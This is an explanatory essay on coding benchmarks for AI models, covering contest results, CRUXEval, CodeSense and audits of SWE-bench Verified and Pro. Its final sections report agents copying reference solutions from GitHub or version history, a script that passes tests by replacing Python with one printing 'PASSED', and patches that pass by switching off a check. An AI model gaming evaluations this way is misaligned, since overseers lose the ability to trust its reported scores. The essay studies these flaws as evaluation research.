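Anyone can download the weights of the other companies' models in the table, and NVIDIA plans to release those of its contest-trained models. Such open models are some months behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved about the same share of all the problems as o4-mini-high did of the easy ones in 2025. Ficek and colleagues don't separate the results by difficulty, so we can't tell from the table how many hard problems the models now solve. The live contests are better evidence because the original 584 problems have been public since at least April 2025, and newer models may have trained on them. NVIDIA removed these problems from its own contest training, but the other companies'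 models may still have trained on them.

### Which criticisms still apply?

OpenAI's system won at AtCoder, on problems that demand original insight above all, despite the weakness in such insight that the medallists found in models in 2025. The claim that expert humans still excel where models fail therefore no longer holds in programming contests. Memory is a poor explanation for the win, since the problems were new and the system had no internet access.

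The criticism about tools is harder to settle, because NVIDIA's system depended on running code and OpenAI's results don't show how its models would do without it. But using tools doesn't rule out reasoning. Human contestants also run their programs. A common technique, which LiveCodeBench Pro describes for o4-mini-high, is to write a slow but simple solution and compare its outputs with those of a faster one on small inputs. This finds errors only if the slow program is right, so the model must first understand what the problem asks for.

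Repeated attempts leave more doubt about what the model understands. With ten attempts instead of one, o4-mini improved most in five topics, including game theory and greedy algorithms, which build a solution by making the best immediate choice at each step. LiveCodeBench Pro notes that such problems can often be solved by guessing a rule. A system that gets 50 submissions, with a score after each, can make many wrong guesses and still succeed. This doesn't make the contest unfair, since human contestants at the IOI have the same allowance. But most people who ask a model for a program have no judge to score each attempt, so the single-program scores in NVIDIA's table are a better guide for them.

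The live results also can't show whether models still make more conceptual errors than people do, because contest scores don't record why a solution failed. There were no unsolved problems to examine at the ICPC and AtCoder finals. To update the 2025 comparison, someone would have to collect failed programs from a current model that was allowed, as people are, to test its code on the sample cases before submitting.

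NVIDIA's small model also raises the question of how well a contest score measures general programming ability. Before its contest training, the model solved 17.6% of LiveCodeBench Pro. Ficek and colleagues then trained it on 1.2 million worked solutions that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had written for other contest problems, and its score rose to 70.7%. A final stage of reinforcement learning added less than a point. The model did more than memorise, since it improved on problems outside its training. But the researchers measured the gain only on contests, and they caution that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

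## CRUXEval and tests of what a program does when run

A model that wins programming contests may find a correct program by running many drafts, so its score doesn't show whether it can tell what a given program does. Some benchmarks test this directly by giving the model a program and having it predict the output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. In a third kind of question, the model must decide whether two programs always behave the same way.

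Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built a widely used benchmark for the first two tasks. Here is one of its functions, slightly shortened:

```python
def f(text):
    text = text.rstrip("a")
    return text.rstrip("e")
```

The model has to predict the output for `"xxxxaaee"`. Python's `rstrip` deletes a given character from the right-hand end of a string until it reaches a different one. The first line strips a's, but the string ends in "e", so nothing changes. The second deletes both e's, so the answer is `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which would be right if the function removed the e's first.

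For input prediction, the model has to find an input that makes the function return `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxxaae"`, which is correct. Many other inputs also work, so the benchmark runs the function on the model's answer to check it. GPT-4's two answers are inconsistent, because a model that can predict that the a's stay when one "e" follows them should be able to predict the same for two.

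The same function shows why comparing programs is hard. The command `text.rstrip("ae")` deletes any mixture of a's and e's from the end. It agrees with `f` on `"xea"`, where both return `"x"`, but on `"xae"` it returns `"x"` and `f` returns `"xa"`. This one input proves that the programs differ, but two programs can match on any number of inputs and still differ on another.

### 800 small functions

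To make the benchmark, Gu and colleagues had Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, write 102,000 Python functions, each using one of 69 standard operations on strings, lists or dictionaries. They ran the functions to get the correct outputs, removed functions that needed difficult arithmetic, and picked 800 at random from the rest. The functions have 3 to 13 lines, and most serve no purpose that a model could guess. A good programmer should be able to work one out in about a minute without notes.

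GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs and 67% of the inputs. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it got 82% and 75%. The best open models got 44% and 47% without written reasoning. The choice of functions gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Even with written reasoning, GPT-4 failed 54 of the output questions on all ten attempts. In one case a name may have misled it:

```python
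def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)
```

This call deletes its second argument from the start of its first. For `f('hymi', 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf')`, the short string doesn't begin with the long one, so the call deletes nothing and the answer is `'hymi'`. GPT-4 instead removed the short string from the long one, as the parameter name `prefix` suggests.

Other errors have less to do with what the program means. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, and Gu and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the mistakes with strings. Later results in *Debugging code world models* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper examines CWM, a Meta model trained on records of running programs, which scored 85.0% on output prediction. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. CRUXEval therefore also measures how well a model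 handles individual letters.

### Does tracing go with writing?

Among models without special further training, higher HumanEval scores tended to go with higher CRUXEval scores. This did not hold for models trained on output from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. WizardCoder 34B, for example, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for its Code Llama base model, but was not significantly better at predicting outputs or inputs. Phi-1, a small model, beat most of the larger ones on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval. Jain and colleagues found a similar gap between HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, so these models may have learned to write short exercises without becoming better at programming in general.

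A model can get much better at tracing programs without getting better at practical programming. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment from CWM's development with an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding records of Python runs to the training data raised the model's CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 18.6% without the records and 18.4% with them. The experiment doesn't show that tracing is useless for real software, because a small model may fail there for many other reasons.

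Training on similar functions also helps. Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 of them, and it matched GPT-4's scores without written reasoning. Accuracy levelled off below 70%, even though half of the training data used the benchmark's own functions with different inputs. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.9% on output prediction after training, compared with between 61% and 69% before, depending on the prompt.

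### CodeSense and real projects

CRUXEval's functions are short and artificial. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *CodeSense* with functions from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java. They ran the projects' code and recorded the values of variables at each statement to get the correct answers to about 4,500 questions.

Many of the questions concern a single statement. For example, the first line of a function that swaps two elements of a list is `temp = a[i]`. If the list starts with 0, 100, 200 and `i` is 2, what value does the line assign to `temp`? The answer is 200, because Python counts positions from zero. Other questions are about how many times a loop repeats, what a variable holds after the loop, whether the program takes a certain branch, or whether two pointers in C refer to the same place in memory.

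Roy and colleagues tested 14 models on CodeSense, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall. No model got more than half of the single-statement Python questions right when it had to work from the function's input, and Claude and GPT-4o mini stayed below 30% in C. When the question covered the first three statements, Claude's accuracy was 20% in Python and under 10% in C. Claude found a correct input for about 12% of small functions. On output prediction, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75% on CRUXEval and 37% on CodeSense.

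The models did better when the answer was almost explicit in the code. They could often work out how many times a loop would repeat if it began with `for i in range(100)`, and that two pointers were equal if the code contained `p = q`. They were worse at predicting the values of variables after a loop.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The standard prompts for single statements told the models to give only the answer, and Roy and colleagues counted only exact matches. Real code also calls functions defined elsewhere, and a reader may be unable to work out their results. But supplying the definitions hardly helped, raising Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on function calls from 18.2% to 19.4%.

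Two of the sample questions also don't match their code. One is about the line `c = 0` where the program has `c = 100`, and the other has as its expected answer a value from a line that would crash because of a misspelled variable. These errors may be in the write-up and not in the data.

In another example, a loop goes through the 11 characters of `' 123456789#'`, and a model predicts 10 iterations. Roy and colleagues take this as a failure to reason about the loop. But a model could understand the loop and still miscount the characters, perhaps by overlooking the space at the start.

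### Longer runs and the models of 2026

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tests models from 2026 and shows how much their performance depends on letting them reason. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard LiveCodeBench problems. The models had to answer four questions about each case without running code. Two questions ask for the program's output, one on an input that gives a short run and the other on an input that gives a longer run. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the longer run, one at a point inside a loop and the other just after the loop ends.

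The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting missing answers as wrong.

| Model | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

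The best of these models can work out most short runs of fairly difficult programs when they use reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol loses about half its score on short runs and far more on the questions about variables. CodeSense's low scores may therefore be due in large part to its answer-only prompts and the age of the models it tested.

All the models still make many errors on long runs. In 2,397 comparisons between a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program, models got only the shorter run right in 528 cases and only the longer run right in 147. Length may not be the only cause, because a longer input can also lead to larger numbers and different branches. The questions about variables are also harder than questions about a single output because they require several values at once.

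A long run doesn't always need a long calculation. One of the programs contains this loop, slightly condensed here:

```python
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

For the short input `00110`, `ans` takes the values 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9, so the output is 9. The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. Tracing the first few repeats shows that `ans` is 2, 6, 12 and 20 after each `01`. These are 1×2, 2×3, 3×4 and 4×5, so after 501 repeats it should be 501×502 = 251,502, which is the correct output. Noticing this pattern is better evidence of understanding than tracing all 1,002 steps correctly, but a correct output doesn't show which method the model used.

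Other programs have no such shortcut. The benchmark includes 30 inputs for a library routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and the other models answered none. These failures are weak evidence of whether a model understands the routine, because a programmer who knew the method well would also struggle to carry it out without a computer.

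Tests of human understanding don't usually require such long calculations. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier experiment in which 63 students and professional programmers read pieces of Java, said whether they understood each piece, and then answered questions about its behaviour. Such questions require some knowledge of what the code does but no thousand-step calculation. In 19.3% of cases, bachelor's students believed they understood the code but answered at most one question correctly.

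A more basic objection is that anyone who wants a program's output can run the program, and coding agents do. Gu and colleagues accept this but argue that a good model should still be able to follow simple code, as a strong programmer can. Roy and colleagues add that some code can't run because parts of it are missing. Running a program on one input also doesn't replace the backwards reasoning a programmer needs to find an input that triggers a fault. These are good reasons to want a model that can trace short pieces of code, but they apply less strongly to simulating a thousand steps.

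### Changing the rules of the language

A model may predict an output correctly because it has seen a lot of similar code. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tried to separate this familiarity from the ability to follow rules. They gave models a complete set of formal rules for a small language that resembles C. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so `+` subtracts and `*` divides. The expression `(10 + 3) * 2` then means `(10 - 3) / 2` in ordinary notation, which is 3 in whole-number division. A model that sticks to the usual meanings will answer 26. In another version, the symbols come from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an ancient language that models have rarely seen, and the rules define what each symbol does.

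Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that models could match formal rules to descriptions in English, and most did this nearly perfectly. The models then had to predict the final values of a program's variables. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs adapted from human-written code. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations, and the last column gives the results of the swapped-symbols test in the second notation.

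| Model | No rules | Usual rules | New symbols | Swapped symbols | Swapped, second notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 77 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 77 | 48 | 2 | 3 |

The comparison between new and swapped symbols is the strongest part of the experiment. Llama got 48% with symbols it had hardly ever seen, so it could apply unfamiliar rules at least some of the time. It got 2% when ordinary symbols had their meanings swapped. The rules were equally complete in both cases, so the model probably kept using the symbols' ordinary meanings.

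The title's claim is too broad, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost perfectly on these programs. QwQ's result was 7% in one notation and 71% in the other, so habit can't fully explain its failures.

Longer programs were harder for every model. One set contains randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. Gemini got 69% of them right with the usual rules, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped ones. In the second notation, it got 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped ones. Since new symbols also lowered the score a good deal, much of the drop seems to come from having to look up unfamiliar rules throughout a long program, which would cause a person to make mistakes too.

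Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked the models for the complete run, with every rule in order and every intermediate state. Only four of the 11 models got any run entirely right, and the best score was 35%. The standard is severe because one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will produce a perfect record of a 100-step run in only 37% of cases (0.99¹⁰⁰).

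The newest models in this study date from 2025, so it doesn't show whether the best models of late 2026 still follow habit rather than rules. Gemini's results suggest they may not for short programs.

### Will the program run?

Low scores on complete runs might reflect the length of the answer more than trouble with the rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* therefore uses a task, called PrEx, in which the model only has to say whether a program runs without error and, if not, which rule it breaks. The study takes 491 valid programs from Thimmaiah and colleagues' collection and makes five faulty copies of each. The faults are dividing by zero, taking the remainder of a division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and putting the loop command `break` or `continue` outside a loop.

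DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was one of the three best models on the short human-written programs. In one notation, it got 98% right with the usual rules, 88% with new symbols and 71% with swapped ones. On the long random programs it got 90%, 57% and 57%. Random guessing would get about 17%.

PrEx is a weak test of whether a model can follow swapped rules throughout a program. The same model that scored 71% on it had almost always failed to predict final values under swapped rules. Only one of the five faults, division by zero, depends directly on a symbol that changes its meaning. A model that ignored the swap could still recognise an undeclared variable or a misplaced `break`. If it missed every division by zero and got everything else right, it would lose about 17 points, since these programs make up a sixth of the total. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 22 points in one notation and 27 in the other.

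On the human-written programs, new symbols lowered scores more than swapped ones did, by a median of 32 points compared with 19. Thimmaiah and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that the new symbols also replaced `break` and `continue`, which the swapped version did not change, and models had particular trouble identifying faults that involved these commands.

The scoring is also strict. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified the remainder after division by zero, but its answer was marked wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. More often, the model missed the fault, calling a faulty program valid in 695 of its 822 errors on programs that a language model had translated from C++.

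PrEx tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Ministral 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek families. Its conclusion that current models struggle to follow supplied rules may not apply to the much stronger commercial models of 2026.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the language and kept the programs. Two 2025 projects they cite, EquiBench and a study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, instead make semantics-preserving changes, which alter a program's text but not its behaviour, and check whether the model still gives the same answer. A study by He and colleagues had found that such changes greatly lower scores in code search, where a model has to recognise a program's purpose. The changes should matter less in output prediction, because a model can work through the code step by step.

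Some evidence supports this. Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in the human-written programs with random strings, and GPT-5 Mini still got every final value right without being given any rules, so it can't have relied on the names.

A model's answer can stay the same when the code is reworded and still be wrong. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what a function returns for 6173. The function returns `'Half Life'` if its input is between 0 and 1000 and isn't 6174. GPT-4 answered `'Half Life'`, though 6173 is far above 1000, and made the same mistake when they rewrote `0 < num < 1000` as `0 < num and num < 1000`.

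Correct answers can come from bad reasoning too, especially when there are few possible answers. The function above can return only two strings, and some weaker models sometimes picked the right one. Qin and colleagues worried that rewarding only correct outputs during training would encourage this. They had their model state the values of the variables after each block of code, and gave it credit for the final output only if all these values were right. On CRUXEval, their model scored 76.9%, compared with 73.5% for a method that rewarded the output alone.

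Part of that gain may come from other changes Qin and colleagues made to the training. Their check also treats a whole loop as one block. In their example, a loop adds the numbers from 0 to 999, and the model only has to state the final total, 499,500. It could reach that total by adding, by using a formula or by a lucky guess. The method therefore can't rule out every right answer with a wrong explanation, although they say it solves the problem completely.

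Thimmaiah and colleagues' results don't measure how often a model reasons wrongly either. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99% of final values right under the usual rules but only 32% of complete runs. Some of the difference may come from faulty reasoning that still reached the right final value, but a model can also reason correctly and then name the wrong rule, as happened in PrEx.

### Evidence from inside a model

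A model's behaviour alone may not show how it reaches its answers, so Jin and Rinard's experiment with the robot language Karel is important. Their small model's activations came to hold information about intermediate states that were not in its training text. CWM's ability to trace programs is less surprising, because its training data included such states.

Jin and Rinard's main control resembles the swapped-symbols test in that it gave the commands new meanings. The new probes did worse, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the original meanings. When Llama keeps treating plus as addition, Thimmaiah and colleagues count it as a failure to follow semantics. But a model that consistently applies the ordinary meaning of plus has learned something about what programs do. It may understand ordinary code but be unable to set that knowledge aside. One could test this by checking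 whether its wrong answers match what the program would output under the usual rules.

One objection to the Karel experiment is that its control is fair only if the new meanings are as easy for a probe to compute as the old ones. Another is that a probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose the next command. Researchers could test this by changing the part of the activations that represents the robot's position and checking whether the model then writes a program that fits the new position.

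Researchers have also started to study the internals of larger models. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) traces how 16 models process simple execution tasks from layer to layer. It also tests models on a sample of CRUXEval questions, where DeepSeek-Coder, with about 7 billion parameters, got 45.5% right without writing out its reasoning. The paper uses the CRUXEval results only to compare the models' overall ability, because its layer-by-layer method doesn't cover answers of that length. The evidence from inside models therefore still comes from much simpler programs than those in the benchmarks.

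## SWE-bench, its Verified and Pro versions, and their audits

SWE-bench uses bug reports and feature requests from real open-source projects to test whether a model can change a large existing program. A later version, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models. The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. In 2026, OpenAI audited Verified and recommended Pro instead, then audited Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

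### How an issue becomes a task

On GitHub, people open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. To resolve it, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code that often includes new tests. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the fix and dropped every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, leaving 2,294 tasks.

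One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its issue is a report that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` matches at the very end of the text or just before a final line break. The developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Their change is the task's gold patch, or reference solution.

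The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests, and must write its own change, called a patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' fix and must now pass. For the Django task, they would check that Django rejects a name with a final line break. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and must still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The median task has 51 tests in the second group. A patch that fails any test in either group counts as a failure.

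Much of the work is finding the code to change. On average, the issue has 195 words, the project has 438,000 lines, and the gold patch adds or removes 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose the files it saw, and 4.8% when it saw exactly the files that the developers had edited. Today's agents find the files themselves.

### Verified and its unfair tests

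Some of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks had vague descriptions, or tests that rejected good solutions. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of them, with three people reviewing each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, about twice its score on the original SWE-bench with the same agent software. Bad tasks had evidently held scores down, although the screening may also have removed some hard ones. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes would take less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

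Early in 2026 the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points above the record of six months before. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

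A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue asks pyreverse to use type hints, so that for `def __init__(self, a: str = None)` the diagram shows that `a` is a string. The developers put some of the code for this in a new function, and their test file contains this line:

```python
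from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a model writes the same function but calls it `read_type_hint`, Python stops at this line with an import error before it runs any test in the file. The patch fails even if it draws every diagram correctly.

OpenAI's example of wide tests is a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The pull request behind it fixed three separate problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed on the other two.

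OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

### Remembered patches

One task that made OpenAI suspicious has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. This memorized detail helped the model meet a requirement that it could not have worked out from the description.

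OpenAI tested three models for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 prompt them: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's answer and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the answer. All three models reproduced the gold patch or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini received only the ID of the username task, `django__django-11099`, and returned the issue's content, the replacement of `$` by `\Z` and the correct line number. Claude quoted a comment from an astronomy library word for word.

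OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch for another Django task, but the two patches behave differently. The task is to stop Django from querying its database when a login has no username. GPT-5.2 recalled the right line, `if username is None or password is None`, but put it too early in the function. Some sites pass the username under another name, such as `email`, and Django needs to look there before running this check. GPT-5.2's version returns before looking there, so those logins would fail. The model reproduced the text of the fix but not its behavior, though it was answering from memory and couldn't see the file.

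These are selected examples, and OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models could recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed models a task's ID and a small part of its issue, then revealed more piece by piece, while experts looked for correct details that weren't in the prompt. For every model, they found clear signs of recall on more than 65% of Verified's tasks, and recall of the patch or tests themselves on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes guess.

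A model that can recall a patch may still be able to solve the task without it. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore disguised the tasks and ran four models on them as agents. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files, functions and classes (`QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`, for instance), changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code around the bug. They ran the projects' tests to check that the reordered and rewritten code still worked as before and still had the bug. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most.

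Familiarity with the tasks is a better explanation for the drop on Verified than added difficulty. As in code search, renaming could make a task harder by removing useful information, but scores held steady when the same changes were made to tasks newer than the models, although the agents needed more steps. The experiment may understate the effect of memory, because a model could still recognise a well-known bug from a reworded description. Three of the four models were small, cheap versions, so the strongest models may rely on memory to a different extent.

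### Wrong patches that pass and correct ones that fail

The developers of these projects wrote their tests to check one particular fix. Such tests can reject a different fix that works, as in the pylint task, or accept a fix that doesn't work.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, observed that SWE-bench runs only the test files changed in the original pull request. They took the passing patches of three agents on Verified and ran all of each project's tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. Others passed all the tests but were still wrong. In one SymPy task, creating the point (1, 2) in a certain mode caused an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. One agent's patch removed the error by switching off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so SymPy would also accept a point whose coordinates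 really were imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that undetected errors of both kinds raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a larger effect. It used language models to write additional tests, including some designed to catch plausible but wrong patches. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all by the 30 top-ranked systems on Verified, 19.78% failed the new tests. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

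Some of these failures are open to dispute. In one issue, Django needs to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password `secret`, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues' new test uses passwords that aren't text, such as whole numbers, and all 25 patches fail it. A careful programmer might well allow for this case, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention it, so OpenAI's engineers might have called the new test too wide.

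In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for the opposite error. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. This method caught 89% of the tasks that people had already found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks known to be fair. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified. In one of them, the issue's requirement is that a date form shouldn't crash when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the form to return exactly `0-0-0`. A patch that returns what the person typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the test.

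Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests for the flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed the loosened tests. Counting these patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to the score of each of the top 30 systems, or about 7 to 12 points. Some of the patches are probably wrong, because 29% of failed patches also passed when Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

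For the best systems on Verified, stricter tests lower the score by an average of 14.6 points, and fairer tests raise it by 7 to 12 points. These two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total score, though not on individual tasks, so the published scores may be less wrong than either study suggests on its own. Neither study addresses memorization, since a memorized gold patch will pass any valid test.

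### Pro and its first audit

Scale AI designed Pro to avoid several of these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The public tasks use Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench.

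Deng and colleagues chose public projects with licences such as the GPL, which restrict reuse of the code. They hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on it and so keep the solutions out of training data. They also added a list of requirements to each task description and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. For the pylint task, the description would have included the name `get_annotation` for the function the model had to write.

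GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from start-ups. The gap could mean that public code is more familiar to the model, but the start-ups' code may also be harder to work with.

When OpenAI stopped using Verified in February 2026, it recommended Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. The next day, an independent auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, based partly on Claude's reading of the tests, and called Pro much worse than Verified. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. For example, one task requires that people can register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. The auditor suspected that Scale AI had collected any change that touched a test file, even if the developers had only adjusted old tests to fit new code.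 The added requirements also often went far beyond what the tests needed and described how the developers had written their solution.

In one task, the tests reject correct solutions. The task comes from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, and concerns a rule called "is not one of". The number 3 is not in the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, so the rule should give true, but the test requires false. Flipt's developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and written tests that matched the mistake. They fixed it later, but the benchmark contains the earlier version.

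### What a score of 80.3% can mean

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this increase probably comes from better agent software. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4-mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex software.

OpenAI then examined Pro as it had examined Verified. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an automated filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI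 coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue, in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two.

A task counted as broken is not always impossible to pass. The agent review classed 4.1% of all tasks as having tests that check too little, which makes a task easier. The other broken tasks make up 23.3% of the benchmark (27.4% − 4.1%), or 170 tasks. If all of them were impossible for anyone who relied on the description, a model relying on it could score at most 76.7%, or 561 tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of the 170. If it solved 90% of the other 561, it passed 82 of the 170.

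A strict test rejects many correct patches, but a model can pass it without having seen the solution if it happens to choose the expected name or message, or infers it from similar code in the project. Aggarwal and Hu's results support this, since the top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on Verified. A model may also have seen the solution in training or found it while working on the task. The score alone doesn't show which happened, and OpenAI doesn't name the model or the setup behind the 80.3%.

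OpenAI's audit probably missed many lenient tests. People reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter picked out. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task with lenient tests produces few failures. This may be why leniency was the most common fault in the random sample of 100 tasks but a minor one in OpenAI's results. Even on the same 286 tasks, the engineers named it as the main fault more than twice as often as the AI agents did (9.4% of the benchmark against 4.1%).

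### Copied answers and repaired tasks

Agents working on Pro could also look up the solution. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, each task came with the project's full version history, which included the developers' fix. An agent with internet access could also find the fix on GitHub. Scale AI and another AI company, Reflection AI, measured the effect when they revised the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks again. The other 114 are 15.6% of the public tasks, which is much larger than most differences between leading models, although a few of the 114 may have failed by chance on the second attempt.

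Pro's original software ran the tests in the same environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could pass without changing the project. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple script could get full marks by replacing the Python program in that environment with one that prints "PASSED". The new version copies the patch into a clean environment before running the tests.

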